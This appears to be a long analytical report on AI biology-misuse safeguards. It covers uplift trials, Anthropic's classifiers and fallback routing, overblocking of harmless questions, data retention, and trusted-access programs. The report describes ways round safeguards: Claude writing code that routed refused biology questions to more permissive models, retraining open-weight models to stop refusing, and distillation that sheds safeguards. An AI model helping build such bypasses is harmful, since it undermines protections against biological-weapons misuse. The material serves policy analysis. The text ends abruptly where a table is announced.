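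Exams can also mislead about how much a model helps novices. Experts write the questions in technical language and include the relevant details, but a beginner may not know what to ask and may not notice when an answer is wrong. To measure uplift, researchers have to compare people who have a model with people who don't.

Early comparisons of this kind used written plans. In 2024 OpenAI gave GPT-4 to some experts and students and only the internet to others, and found at most a mild benefit that was not statistically significant, according to a review in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026). A year later Anthropic gave participants up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a hypothetical weapon, and biodefense experts graded the plans. People with Claude Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as the internet-only group, and those with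 the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 scored 1.70 times as high. Their plans also had substantially fewer critical failures.

Better models probably explain part of the difference between these results, though the tasks and grading also differed. Anthropic called its trial an imperfect proxy, because writing a plan doesn't show whether someone can obtain materials or keep going after failures.

Trials with specialists are more relevant to the broad limits on Fable. In 2026, alongside Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic reported a trial with 33 doctoral-level biologists. Those with a model earned 64 percent of the available points, compared with 37 percent for those with only the internet. Nobody produced a plan that the graders considered fully workable. In August Anthropic went further and said its assessments showed that Fable 5 could give a malicious user "significant uplift." The announcement gave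 no figures, so readers can't tell how large the effect was or whether it applied mainly to novices or experts.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest computer-based trial with novices. In the trial, 57 people with little biology experience worked on difficult problems from eight sets of tasks. Some could use several AI models, mostly from the first half of 2025, while others had only ordinary internet search. The people with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95 percent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87).

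Novices with models also beat experts on three of the four sets where Zhang and colleagues had expert scores. The comparison favored the novices, because the experts had no AI and only 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the novices had ample time. The models often did better alone than with a novice in charge, so many participants evidently ignored good advice or failed to ask for it. Nearly 90 percent of participants said they had little difficulty getting dual-use information despite the models' safeguards. Safeguards in 2025 were much narrower than Fable's, and if the information was dangerous, this result supports broader ones.

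### Harmless work in a real laboratory

The best evidence on physical laboratory work comes from a trial that the nonprofit Active Site ran in the summer of 2025, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had almost no laboratory experience. For eight weeks they worked alone on five harmless tasks that stood in for the skills needed to make a virus. The tasks ranged from measuring small volumes of liquid to growing cells and assembling DNA.

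Half the participants had internet access, and the other half also had models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with the safety classifiers switched off. Most of these models, including Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, dated from the first half of 2025. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 came out during the trial, and participants with model access could use them for the remaining weeks. The staff who judged the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

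Only four of the 77 participants with access to AI models (5.2 percent) and five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6 percent) completed the three core tasks. These low completion rates support the premise that expertise is an obstacle, since participants had a fully equipped laboratory and two months to learn. They also show that mid-2025 models fell far short of removing that obstacle for most beginners.

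The models did help with parts of the work. In the cell-growing task, 68.8 percent of the people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3 percent of those without them, though this difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Those with models also succeeded about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues divided the tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of them, a larger share of the people with models completed the step.

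A later analysis combined all five tasks and estimated that using a model would make success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95 percent range was 0.74 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with anything from a moderate reduction in the success rate to more than a doubling. Fewer people finished than the trial was designed for, so it had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing the core tasks. The trial is good evidence against a very large benefit from those models, but only weak evidence against a moderate one.

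Experts had expected more. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 superforecasters (people with strong records of predicting events) and 47 specialists in biosecurity and virology. On average, they predicted that 27 percent of the AI group and 12 percent of the internet group would complete the core tasks.

Participants' experiences help explain the gap between exam results and laboratory results. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials for the DNA assembly task. Two in five people in the AI group never uploaded a picture to a model. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, which makes sense for skills that are easier to learn by watching than by reading.

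| Trial | Participants | AI models | Work | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | 50 experts, 50 students | GPT-4 | Written tasks | At most a mild benefit, not significant |
| Anthropic, 2024 | 8 people | An early Claude model | Basic laboratory protocols | No benefit seen |
| Anthropic, 2025 | People with up to two days each | Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | Written plans | Scores 2.53 and 1.70 times as high |
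| Pilot, 2025 | 10 novices | OpenAI's o1 | Laboratory task | Slight advantage, too few people to be sure |
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 novices | Mostly early to mid-2025 | Computer-based problems | 4.16 times as accurate |
| Hong and colleagues | 153 novices | Mid-2025 | Eight weeks of laboratory tasks | No significant difference in completion |
| Anthropic, 2026 | 33 biologists | Models up to Claude Mythos Preview | Written plans | 64 percent of points, against 37 percent |

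The models helped people substantially with written tasks, but their benefit in laboratory work was small and uncertain. However, the people in the laboratory trials were all novices, and Fable 5.2 is more than a year newer than most of the models they used. The laboratory results therefore weaken the case for strict limits on the 2025 models more than they weaken the case for limits now. They have even less bearing on how much models could help experts, who already know how to grow cells.

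### Anthropic's report of apparent weapons-related use

On 10 September 2026 Anthropic published five cases in which scientists had used Claude for work that could support the development of biological weapons. The cases were part of a 154-page report on misuse, according to Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons*. Anthropic said that, to its knowledge, no private company had published such evidence before.

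*Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI*, an Associated Press story (Ortutay, 2026), describes a case that began in May, when a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have made the mosquito-borne chikungunya virus more harmful. The applicants appeared to be civilians, but the work was to take place at a military research institute. Anthropic traced the request to a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where the company doesn't offer it.

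Anthropic banned the accounts, but the platform's operator returned within days. The operator then built a system that sent biology questions to other companies' more permissive models. Claude wrote much of the code, which the operator had described to it as a fix for excessive refusals.

In another case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude about how bird flu adapts to mammals. The classifiers restricted this person to two of Anthropic's weakest models, Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, and the company judged their help mostly clerical. A third user had Claude Opus 5 draft an entire grant application in about an hour. The application was on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, and the classifiers allowed it because the stated aim was to weaken a virus.

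The remaining two cases involved venoms and toxins. One researcher was looking for new painkillers in a collection of molecules that also included some that could paralyze. The classifiers mostly let this work through by design, because Anthropic had built them to keep novices away from known weapons.

These cases are good evidence that intent is hard to read, but much weaker evidence that anyone was building a weapon. Anthropic said that it was not claiming the scientists intended harm, and that the cases were not evidence of an imminent threat. When it reviewed 30 days of activity associated with hostile states' institutions, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. None of the five cases involved Fable or Mythos.

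The report met "some skepticism," according to the Reuters story carried by Geo News. That skepticism is reasonable, partly because Anthropic withheld the names of the institutions and countries to avoid exposing scientists who might be innocent, so outsiders can't check its judgment. Anthropic also banned the accounts in the toxin cases for using Claude from unsupported regions, which is a violation whether or not the research was dangerous.

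Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the conclusion. It argued that the only safe way to offer the strongest biology abilities is through programs for trusted users, and it opened such a program to biologists the following week. Ortutay noted that the company was planning to sell shares to the public and that one of its researchers had resigned over safety concerns two days earlier. These circumstances don't make the cases false, and some details embarrass Anthropic, such as Claude's help in building a way around its own safeguards. A company inventing a convenient story would probably have left those details out.

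### Skill and materials as remaining obstacles

Critics of strict limits argue that lack of information was never the main obstacle. A would-be attacker also needs equipment, materials, hands-on skill and patience, which no chatbot can supply. The Active Site trial supports this view, and in one respect it understates the difficulty, because its participants didn't have to set up a laboratory or obtain supplies.

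Anthropic has replied that the physical obstacles are shrinking. DNA has become cheaper to order, and suppliers sell standard kits for many procedures. The company also suspects that people overrate tacit knowledge, or skill that is hard to put into words. The Active Site results partly support this. More than half of the beginners without AI learned to keep cells alive, which the organizers had expected to be harder, but nearly everyone failed the other core tasks.

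The objection is strongest when the concern is a lone amateur. It is weaker for a trained scientist or a group with its own laboratory, who already have the practical skills and equipment. It could also weaken for amateurs if more laboratories let customers send instructions to robots, as Ginkgo does, because customers would no longer need to do the work by hand.

### DNA screening as an alternative control

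Many projects in modern biology begin with an order for custom-made DNA. Before shipping, the company that makes the DNA can compare the order with known dangerous sequences and check the customer. This screening has advantages over limiting a model. The screener sees a specific sequence instead of an ambiguous question, and the check works no matter which model the customer used, if any. It also leaves people who have no plans to order DNA free to ask about biology.

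Screening DNA orders also has gaps. A laboratory that already holds samples of a virus may not need to order its DNA, and Anthropic thought the bird flu researcher's group probably had such samples. Toxins can come from animals or plants. Screening also can't catch orders placed with companies that don't screen. Anthropic supports stronger screening in addition to its own limits, which is reasonable because each can catch some cases the other misses. But if screening became universal and reliable, the case for blocking ordinary professional biology on public models would be weaker.

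### Open-weight models

An open-weight model is one whose files anyone can download and run on their own computers. The developer can train it to refuse dangerous requests, but users can retrain it to stop refusing, and the developer can't watch what they do or ban them. If such models are good enough at biology, limits on Fable mostly inconvenience honest customers, because malicious users can switch to an open-weight model.

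The platform in Anthropic's chikungunya case had already begun switching to more permissive models for questions that Claude would refuse. The supply of open-weight models is also growing. Reflection AI introduced one, Beam, in its *Beam Model Technical Report*, published in November 2026. Before anyone retrains it, Beam refuses or redirects an average of 88.9 percent of harmful requests, which Reflection AI presents as a strong result for its class.

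The usual reply is that limiting access to the strongest closed models still delays the spread of their most dangerous abilities, as long as those models are better at biology than anything people can download. The delay is valuable mainly if governments and companies use it to improve DNA screening, vaccines and disease surveillance. The bird flu case is a small example of the benefit, since the researcher who couldn't get past the classifiers ended up with weaker help.

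Distillation, in which developers train one model on another's answers, could shorten the delay. Anthropic says Alibaba, whose Qwen family includes open-weight models, ran an unauthorized distillation campaign that involved more than 151 million exchanges with Claude between May and July. Anthropic also found that a distilled model can help people gain dangerous biological abilities even when the copied exchanges contain little biology, and that the model doesn't inherit Claude's safeguards. Blocking biology questions can't prevent this copying, because developers can collect the answers they need by asking about programming and logic.

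## How biology requests from the public are blocked or rerouted

A scientist at a small vaccine company might ask Claude Fable to redesign part of a protein so that it lasts longer in storage. The request is ordinary, but it counts as molecular design, which Anthropic doesn't let the public do with Fable. A different model will probably answer instead.

### The path of one request

The safety classifier checks the request first. According to Anthropic, it looks for restricted biology tasks and harmful output. If it finds neither, Fable answers and the user never notices the check. Otherwise, the request goes to Claude Opus 5, and Anthropic tells the user about the switch.

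People can also put biology questions to Opus 5 directly. These don't trigger a fallback, because Anthropic considers the model less dangerous in this area, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Anthropic has long blocked a narrow set of questions about biological weapons on its models, so those can still fail on Opus 5, but the vaccine scientist's request should get through.

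Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the product page for the current version, recommends Opus 5.5 for most everyday work but names the older Opus 5 as the fallback for biology. The benchmark scores on the same page suggest why. With its safeguards off, Opus 5.5 scored 82.6 percent on designing new protein binders, close to the 85.1 percent for Mythos 5.2 and above the 79.1 percent for Mythos 5.1. If the classifier sent flagged requests to Opus 5.5, it would achieve little unless that model kept strict safeguards of its own.

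The switch is automatic in most of Anthropic's own apps, but developers who reach Fable through the API, the interface that lets their software call the model, have to set up the fallback themselves. At the June launch, flagged API requests were refused unless the customer had enabled a retry on Opus, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, also from DeepLearning.AI. A refusal halfway through a long automated analysis may stop the whole job, whereas someone using a chat window can rephrase the question. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reported that some users' sessions stopped mid-task.

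Material other than the user's own words may also trigger a classifier. Opus 5's cybersecurity check uses a probe to monitor the model's internal activity on every request and passes anything suspicious to a second model, which evaluates the input and output. The check covers everything the model reads, including files, search results and connected tools. Anthropic's August post on biology is less detailed. If the biology check covers the same material, asking Fable to summarize a folder could trigger a fallback because one of the files is a virology paper.

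### From written rules to a boundary

The classifier learned its categories from examples that Anthropic made using a set of written rules, which the company calls a constitution. (Claude has a separate constitution that describes its values.) Anthropic trains the classifier on examples because people can word the same question in endless ways, so the rules can't sort requests by themselves.

For example, one hypothetical rule might allow explanations of common medical tests, and another might restrict advice on altering a virus. The training data would include many differently worded requests of both kinds, each correctly labeled. After enough examples, the classifier can usually sort a request that no rule explicitly covers.

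This method lets Anthropic change what it blocks by rewriting the rules and retraining the classifier, as it did in the summer of 2026. Over several weeks, staff rewrote the constitution to describe harmless uses in detail and asked internal and outside experts for comments. They then produced new training data, retrained the classifier, and checked that it still generally flagged harmful content and dual-use research.

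Anthropic places biology requests on a spectrum from clearly harmless, through dual-use research, to clearly harmful, and wants to block the last two groups. But a classifier makes mistakes about requests near its boundary, so a boundary set exactly where dual-use research begins would let some of that research through. Anthropic therefore sets the boundary closer to the harmless end and accepts that Fable will not answer a band of requests that are very likely harmless. It calls this band a safety margin. A wider margin lets fewer dangerous requests through but denies answers to a larger number of ordinary users.

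Anthropic counts a false positive when the classifier flags content outside the restricted categories. The vaccine scientist's request is harmless, but it involves molecular design, which is a restricted category, so Anthropic doesn't count the block as a false positive. Fable would therefore still be closed to most professional biologists even if Anthropic eliminated every false positive under this definition.

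### The June launch and the August revision

Anthropic deliberately blocked almost all biology requests when it launched Fable 5 in June. It had a very broad classifier ready and needed more time to build a precise one. Anthropic said the alternative was to hold back the whole model for weeks or months. Programmers and most other customers therefore got Fable sooner, but people with biology questions got worse answers.

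The blocks affected clearly harmless questions. The Verge found that a basic question about mitochondria, which supply a cell's energy, went to the weaker model. Constantin called the overblocking "a running joke" and quoted one observer's complaint that Fable "still refuses to answer how babies are made."

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, saw fallbacks on roughly 8 percent of the tasks in its Intelligence Index, which combines ten tests. Anthropic said at launch that fallbacks occurred in under 5 percent of sessions. The two figures are compatible because Anthropic's counts customers' sessions instead of test questions. Both include fallbacks for other reasons, such as cybersecurity, so neither gives the rate for biology.

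On 7 August Anthropic replaced the classifier with the retrained one. In the company's tests, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85 percent across its products. This mainly helped people asking everyday questions, such as those about their symptoms, laboratory results or biology homework. Doctors and nurses could also get more help with clinical tasks.

The August revision left virology, toxicology and molecular design blocked. Anthropic said that Fable "isn't yet usable for professional biology research and drug development." The revision therefore changed almost nothing for a vaccine scientist, although Fable would now answer a question about a child's rash.

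By August, the company had also upgraded the fallback model for flagged biology requests from Claude Opus 4.8, which it used in June, to Opus 5. The upgrade probably helped professional biologists more than the new classifier did, since most of their work was still going to Opus.

### What changed in Fable 5.1 and 5.2

Anthropic did not loosen its biological safeguards further when it released Fable 5.1 in September. The model's *System Card* (2026), Anthropic's report on its tests and safeguards, confirms that the biological safeguards are the same as on Fable 5. The release announcement reported about 60 percent fewer interventions per session, but only for the cybersecurity safeguards in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

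In September, Anthropic also described August's 85 percent reduction more narrowly, as applying to harmless elementary questions and not to biology-related fallbacks in general. The improvement is therefore for patients and students, and a research biologist can't use the figure to estimate how often Fable will answer.

Anthropic released Fable 5.2 in November and gives no new figure for false positives on the product page. It expanded its verification programs around the time of the release, so the main change for biologists was a better chance of getting permission to use Mythos.

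| Version | Biology the public could do with it | Where flagged biology requests went |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 at launch, June 2026 | Almost none | Claude Opus 4.8 |
| Fable 5 after the August revision | Most everyday health and school questions, and more clinical work | Claude Opus 5 |
| Fable 5.1, September 2026 | The same as after the August revision | Claude Opus 5 |
| Fable 5.2, November 2026 | No announced figure for any change | Claude Opus 5 |

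### Why nearly all blocked requests are harmless

If harmful requests are rare, even an accurate classifier will block more harmless requests than harmful ones, sometimes many more.

A classifier might catch 95 percent of harmful biology requests and wrongly block 5 percent of harmless ones. If the public sends 1,000,000 requests and 10 are harmful, the classifier blocks, on average, 9.5 harmful requests and about 50,000 harmless ones. Only about one blocked request in 5,300 is harmful.

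If the company cuts wrongful blocks by 85 percent, the error rate on harmless requests falls from 5 percent to 0.75 percent. The classifier then blocks about 7,500 harmless requests, and 42,500 more people get Fable's answer. But only about one blocked request in 790 is harmful, so a block is still very weak evidence against the person who triggered it.

The number of harmful requests that get through depends on a separate error rate, which the 85 percent figure doesn't include:

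| Invented case | Harmless requests blocked | Harmful requests stopped | Harmful requests missed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Original classifier | about 50,000 | 9.5 | 0.5 |
| 85 percent fewer wrongful blocks, still catches 95 percent | about 7,500 | 9.5 | 0.5 |
| 85 percent fewer wrongful blocks, catches only 60 percent | about 7,500 | 6 | 4 |

A company could truthfully announce an 85 percent reduction in either of the last two cases, although the second has eight times as many misses. Moving the boundary toward the harmful end is the easy way to reduce wrongful blocks, but it tends to increase misses. Better training can reduce both errors at once, and Anthropic says its new classifier is better at telling harmless requests from dual-use ones. Anthropic also says the classifier still "generally" fires on harmful content, which is encouraging, but without a rate, readers can't tell which row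 of the table is closer to its actual performance.

Harmful requests that a classifier misses are also harder to measure than harmless ones it blocks. When it blocks a question about photosynthesis, the user complains and staff can see the mistake, but nobody reports a harmful request that got through. The company therefore has to write its own test requests and hope they resemble a real attacker's.

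### OpenAI's general-access models

OpenAI also puts biology filters on its general-access models, including filters it switched off for SecureBio's tests. It is unclear how often these filters block harmless questions, so a direct comparison with Fable isn't possible.

OpenAI appears to leave more professional biology open to the public than Anthropic does. Its free plugin for scientific databases would make little sense if its general-access models refused most research questions. Anthropic sends such questions to Opus 5, but that is also a capable model, so biologists without special approval may notice less difference between the two companies than they would expect from the policies.

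Because GPT-Rosalind is a separate, specialized model, OpenAI can keep it from the public entirely without changing its general-access models. Fable and Mythos are the same model, so Anthropic has to rely on a classifier to separate what the public gets from what approved biologists get.

The clearest documented difference between the two companies is how they handle business customers' data. In August, Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reported that OpenAI was preparing a safety system for businesses that don't want the company to keep their conversations. OpenAI designed it for eligible enterprise and API customers, and it doesn't cover consumer ChatGPT subscribers.

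### Why Anthropic keeps conversations for 30 days

A classifier that checks one request at a time can miss a project spread over many requests. For example, the researcher in Anthropic's September report exchanged thousands of messages with Claude about bird flu, many of which would probably look routine on their own. People also try to get around classifiers. Anthropic thinks it probably can't prevent every attempt, so it aims to make them slow and difficult enough that it can notice them in time.

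For these reasons, since 9 June Anthropic has kept each prompt and answer from Fable and Mythos for 30 days. *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that automated systems use the stored data to look for patterns across requests. Anthropic already kept conversations from its consumer plans, so the rule mainly affected businesses with zero data retention, an arrangement under which the company keeps none of their prompts or answers.

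By default, no one at Anthropic can read the stored conversations. If the automated systems flag one, a small group of approved reviewers can open it. Each access is recorded in a log that the reviewers can't alter. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless the systems have flagged it or the law requires Anthropic to keep it. Anthropic has said it won't train new models on this data.

The rule was commercially risky because banks, hospitals and law firms often can't let a supplier store their data. In one of its periodic reports on catastrophic risks, quoted by Axios, Anthropic said it expected the rule to be unpopular and to "pose real risks to our business success," especially if competitors didn't follow. OpenAI was offering the opposite within days.

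Anthropic responded with Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, announced around the release of Fable 5.1. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes how it works. The customer can store the conversations in its own cloud account, under its own encryption keys. Anthropic's automated systems analyze a moving window of recent traffic for signs of serious misuse, including attempts to develop biological weapons capabilities and the use of stolen passwords. The system sends any flags to the customer, whose staff investigate, so no Anthropic employee has to read the conversations.

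This design should work well against an outsider who has stolen an employee's account, because the customer wants to catch the thief. It is less reassuring if the people running the organization misuse the model, since they would receive the flags. Anthropic says the system lets it detect and respond to misuse, but in that announcement it does not explain what it would do if a customer ignored a flag about biology.

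Anthropic planned to introduce the system in phases from the fall, but still lists it as not yet available on its Fable 5.2 product page. Until it is, eligible customers can use Fable with zero data retention. The classifier still checks each of their requests, but Anthropic can't connect one week's requests with the next. Anthropic therefore monitors some of its largest customers the least for now, which is hard to reconcile with its view that retention is essential. The risk may be modest because Anthropic knows who these customers are, but the company has warned that stolen business accounts are hard to detect without monitoring.

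### The pause on general releases

In late November, Dario Amodei wrote in an essay that Anthropic had "recently paused the general release of new frontier models" until it could improve its misuse classifiers, which were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require" (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). The pause had already delayed some launches.

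Press coverage made the pause on releases easy to confuse with another delay in the same essay. In the passage Johnson quotes, the pause has no fixed length and ends when the classifiers improve. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports a six-week delay to pretraining, the first main stage of building a model. According to Lotz, Anthropic wanted the time mainly to protect the model's files from theft and improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as its developers intend. Johnson instead describes six weeks as the length of the delay to the model's release.

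Amodei didn't say in that passage whether the biology classifiers, the cybersecurity classifiers or both had fallen short. The pause also doesn't appear to cover Fable 5.2, which Anthropic had released three weeks earlier and still sells.

The decision differs from the one Anthropic made in June, when it released Fable despite having an imprecise biology classifier and set the boundary so wide that it caught almost everything. Anthropic could have done that again, so a wider boundary may not fix the problem this time. In cybersecurity, for example, Anthropic can't block everything that resembles an attack without blocking a lot of ordinary programming, which is much of what customers pay for. A classifier that people can trick also stays unreliable no matter how many subjects it covers.

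Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the chance of someone using a model to build a biological weapon depends on the developer's safeguards and how the developer tests them. Anthropic gives up sales for as long as the pause lasts, which is evidence that he means it. The pause also means that weak classifiers can now delay a new model for everyone, including the great majority who never ask about biology.

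## How outside researchers are approved for wider access

In a trusted-access program, the company finds out who the applicants are, where they work and what they plan to do, whereas a safety classifier assesses the text of a request. The company gives approved applicants looser safeguards and monitors how they use the model.

Anthropic was approving some users this way before it had a formal program for biologists. As part of its AI Safety Level 3 protections, it let them work with models whose answers the classifiers didn't restrict. Its staff vetted these users by hand, checking that their organizations were legitimate, complied with Anthropic's policies, and protected their information well. The last check matters because anyone who steals an approved scientist's password also gets the scientist's permissions.

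### Anthropic's program for biologists

When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it planned to give selected researchers a version that removed the biology and chemistry safeguards but kept the cybersecurity ones, according to The Decoder. Biologists couldn't apply yet. On a help page from that period, Anthropic said only that it planned to "consider ways to open up allocations" for dual-use research, and offered to notify people who signed up.

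By September the plan had become the Life Sciences Verification Program, and the model was now Mythos 5.1. R&D World reported that the program was initially invitation-only, for selected US organizations. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026), a guide to the release by the consulting firm IntuitionLabs, noted on 5 September that Anthropic had not published detailed eligibility criteria. Anthropic opened the program to applicants within two weeks.

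IntuitionLabs linked the lack of detail to a concern of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that works on AI safety. The Forum worries that publications about AI and biological threats can help attackers. That is a good reason to keep the warning signs of misuse secret, since an attacker who knew them could avoid them. It is a weaker reason to withhold the basic entry requirements, such as which documents a laboratory must provide. Publishing these might help someone prepare a false application, but honest applicants need them to apply.

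Press reports on the opening described two kinds of approval. Standard-use approval covers a team and must be renewed every year. High-risk approval covers a single project for six months, and Anthropic removes the life sciences blocks for that project. A team that improves antibodies would presumably need standard-use approval, and a team that alters viruses would presumably need high-risk approval.

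The shorter term for high-risk work makes sense because research plans change. A group might get approval to weaken a virus and find three months later that a mutation it introduced makes the virus spread more easily. The approval would then no longer describe the group's work. But six months is short for academic research, and a doctoral student with a four-year project might need eight approvals.

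Classifiers still screen approved users' requests. Anthropic's developer guide lists the same categories of blocks for Mythos 5.1 as for Fable 5, and IntuitionLabs concluded that approved users face the same checks with a different threshold. A virologist with high-risk approval who asked Mythos to write an attack on a computer network would still trigger the cybersecurity safeguards.

The remaining blocks can disrupt automated work. When a classifier blocks an API request, the customer's software receives what looks like a successful response, with a field that marks it as a refusal. A program that checks only for errors could miss the refusal and continue with missing data. IntuitionLabs advises research teams to record which model answered each request and when, and to repeat important analyses.

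The biology program's current model is Mythos 5.2, and Anthropic names no other model for approved biologists. Security professionals can get looser safeguards on Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 as well as on Mythos, through a program with three tiers. Subscribers to individual plans such as Pro and Max can apply for one tier, Defense Access. The biology program had no equivalent for individuals at launch.

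Anthropic's announcements of the biology program mention its first participants but don't give an enrollment figure. Two figures from other Anthropic programs are easy to mistake for enrollment counts. Anthropic's *Expanding our support for scientists* (2026) offered scientists 10,000 one-year Claude subscriptions, with standard seats free and seats with higher usage limits at $15 a month. These subscriptions make Claude cheaper but don't loosen its biology safeguards. Anthropic also extended Project Glasswing to about 150 new organizations, but that program gives Mythos to cyberdefenders.

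### Monitoring and the end of access

Anthropic approves applicants based on what they say at the start, so it also monitors how they use the model afterward. Mythos has the same 30-day storage of prompts and answers as Fable, but biologists have fewer ways to avoid it. Until Enterprise Frontier Safeguards is ready, Anthropic allows zero data retention on Mythos 5.2 only for eligible security program customers who already have it. A drug company that has always kept data on its unpublished molecules off Anthropic's servers would have to give that up to use Mythos.

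The company could reduce the exposure somewhat, because Anthropic lets eligible organizations encrypt the stored data with their own keys and get audit logs of access to it. But the automated monitoring still has to read the conversations to work.

Anthropic's thirty-day limit on keeping unflagged conversations is also short compared with a high-risk approval, which lasts six months. If a researcher asked one slightly worrying question every two months, Anthropic would delete each question before the next one arrived, unless its systems had flagged it. A renewal review could fill this gap if the group had to explain what it had done over the whole six months as well as what it planned to do next.

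Under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, customers will investigate flags themselves by default. That seems reasonable for a large drug company with its own security department. But in a university group of eight people, the person who investigates a flag might share an office with the person who caused it. Anthropic could require small groups to send their flags to someone outside the laboratory, such as the university's biosafety officer.

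An approval ends if the team doesn't renew it, and Anthropic can ban an account, as it did in the cases it reported in September. A ban should work better against an approved group than it did against the platform operator in the chikungunya case, who needed only new accounts and was back within days. To regain access, a banned laboratory would need a new organization that could pass the vetting.

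### The US government's part

Anthropic worked with the US government to launch Mythos 5 through Project Glasswing, and later to develop the biology program and enroll its first participants. The announcement doesn't name an agency or explain who did what. Officials might have advised on the screening questions, or they might have approved each participant. If they approved participants, the government could turn down a laboratory that Anthropic wanted to accept.

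In the summer of 2026, the government went beyond advising and interrupted access to Mythos 5 through export controls, which restrict the transfer of certain goods, software and knowledge to other countries. Anthropic restored access for a set of US organizations after the government lifted the controls.

Anthropic's brief notices don't explain why export rules affected customers inside the United States, but US law can treat giving controlled technology to a foreign citizen as an export even when that person is in the country. A company that couldn't check every user's citizenship might have had to switch the model off for everyone.

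Anthropic had earlier extended Project Glasswing to organizations in more than fifteen countries, but after the government lifted the controls, it did not at first offer either the restored Mythos 5 or Mythos 5.1 outside the United States. Anthropic now describes the users of Mythos 5.2 as "vetted organizations" and doesn't mention nationality on the product page, so a laboratory in Europe would have to ask whether it qualifies.

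The episode also gives approved scientists a reason to keep an alternative ready. A group can follow every rule and still lose the model mid-project because of a decision in Washington. If its approval lasts six months, an interruption of a few weeks would use up a good part of that time.

### OpenAI's programs

OpenAI opened GPT-Rosalind to foreign applicants when the preview ended in September, while Anthropic was still limiting Mythos 5.1 to users in the United States.

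OpenAI monitors customers of the lower tier, Rosalind Discovery, more strictly than customers of Rosalind Research, even though Research customers can do riskier work. This is because OpenAI knows less about Discovery customers, who haven't passed the further review that Research customers have, and closer monitoring can partly make up for less vetting.

The weakness of this approach is that a dishonest organization that passed the Research review by mistake would have the fewest safeguards and the lighter monitoring. Anthropic reportedly guards against the same mistake in another way, by making the riskiest approvals the shortest.

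OpenAI has described its criteria most directly for another scheme, the *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, which gives a less restricted version of its services to selected institutions that have service agreements with the company. Before granting access, OpenAI considers how the institution governs its research, including its biosafety and security controls. Such controls typically include trained staff, suitable laboratories and a committee that reviews risky experiments. OpenAI acknowledged that its standard safeguards "can create high friction for some researchers" whose work is beneficial.

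These terms don't apply to GPT-Rosalind, but they show what an AI company can realistically check. OpenAI can ask whether a scientist's employer has a safety committee and whether that committee knows about the project, but it can't tell whether the scientist is honest.

OpenAI has a separate program, Rosalind Biodefense, for work on defending against biological threats. Such work is hard to vet because it often resembles work intended to cause harm.

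### What approval catches and what it misses

Approval helps most with requests that sound dangerous but have a good purpose. One target in Anthropic's binder tests was a protein from Nipah, a virus that kills many of the people it infects. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1's designs for this target and two others bound ten times as tightly as the best entries in public competitions. A classifier that reacted to the virus's name might block such a request, although a molecule that binds to the virus could be a first step toward a treatment. A reviewer who had read the project plan would understand why the scientist was asking.

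Mistakes in approving a team last longer than mistakes in screening a single request. A team approved by mistake may get answers for a year, while an attacker who gets one request past a classifier gets only one answer.

Vetting does not stop a thief who logs in as an approved scientist, because the scientist has already passed the checks. Monitoring may detect a login from a new country or a sudden change of subject, but it is much less likely to detect a thief who works in the same field as the scientist and asks similar questions.

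A dishonest member of an approved group is even harder to catch, because the account, location and topic all match what the company expects. Identity checks confirm who someone is but can't reveal what they intend to do, and the group's leader may not know either.

These risks grow with the program. Suppose a company approves 500 organizations with 20 users each, and someone steals or misuses about 1 in 5,000 accounts each year. With 10,000 accounts, the company should expect two bad ones a year. If it expands to 5,000 organizations of the same size, it should expect 20. Even if monitoring caught 80 percent of those, four would escape notice, twice as many as in the smaller program with no monitoring. Expansion might still be worthwhile, since it would give 90,000 more scientists access, but the company would need better monitoring to keep the risk from rising.

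DNA screening can catch some of what the AI company misses. IntuitionLabs compares the access programs with the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, a group of DNA makers formed in 2009 whose members screen all orders for double-stranded genes. A dishonest scientist with access to Mythos might still have to place an order that passes one of these companies' screening.

Approval also fails when it turns away people who mean no harm. A retired virologist or a biologist between jobs may be skilled and honest but have no safety committee, security staff or service agreement. Fable treats such people like everyone else, and they may have no way to apply to a program for organizations. Even Anthropic's discounted subscriptions for scientists require a principal investigator (the head of a research group) or someone equivalent at an academic or nonprofit institution.

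Relying on institutions is practical for the companies because a university has a public record, can discipline its staff, and has already checked many of the things an AI company would otherwise have to check itself. Still, a possible compromise is to follow Anthropic's security program, which gives individuals one limited tier. In biology, such a tier might let an independent scientist design proteins but not work on viruses.

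### Three invented applicants

A hospital doctor, an antibody company and a university virology group would need very different things from these programs. The table gives the likely route for a typical request from each.

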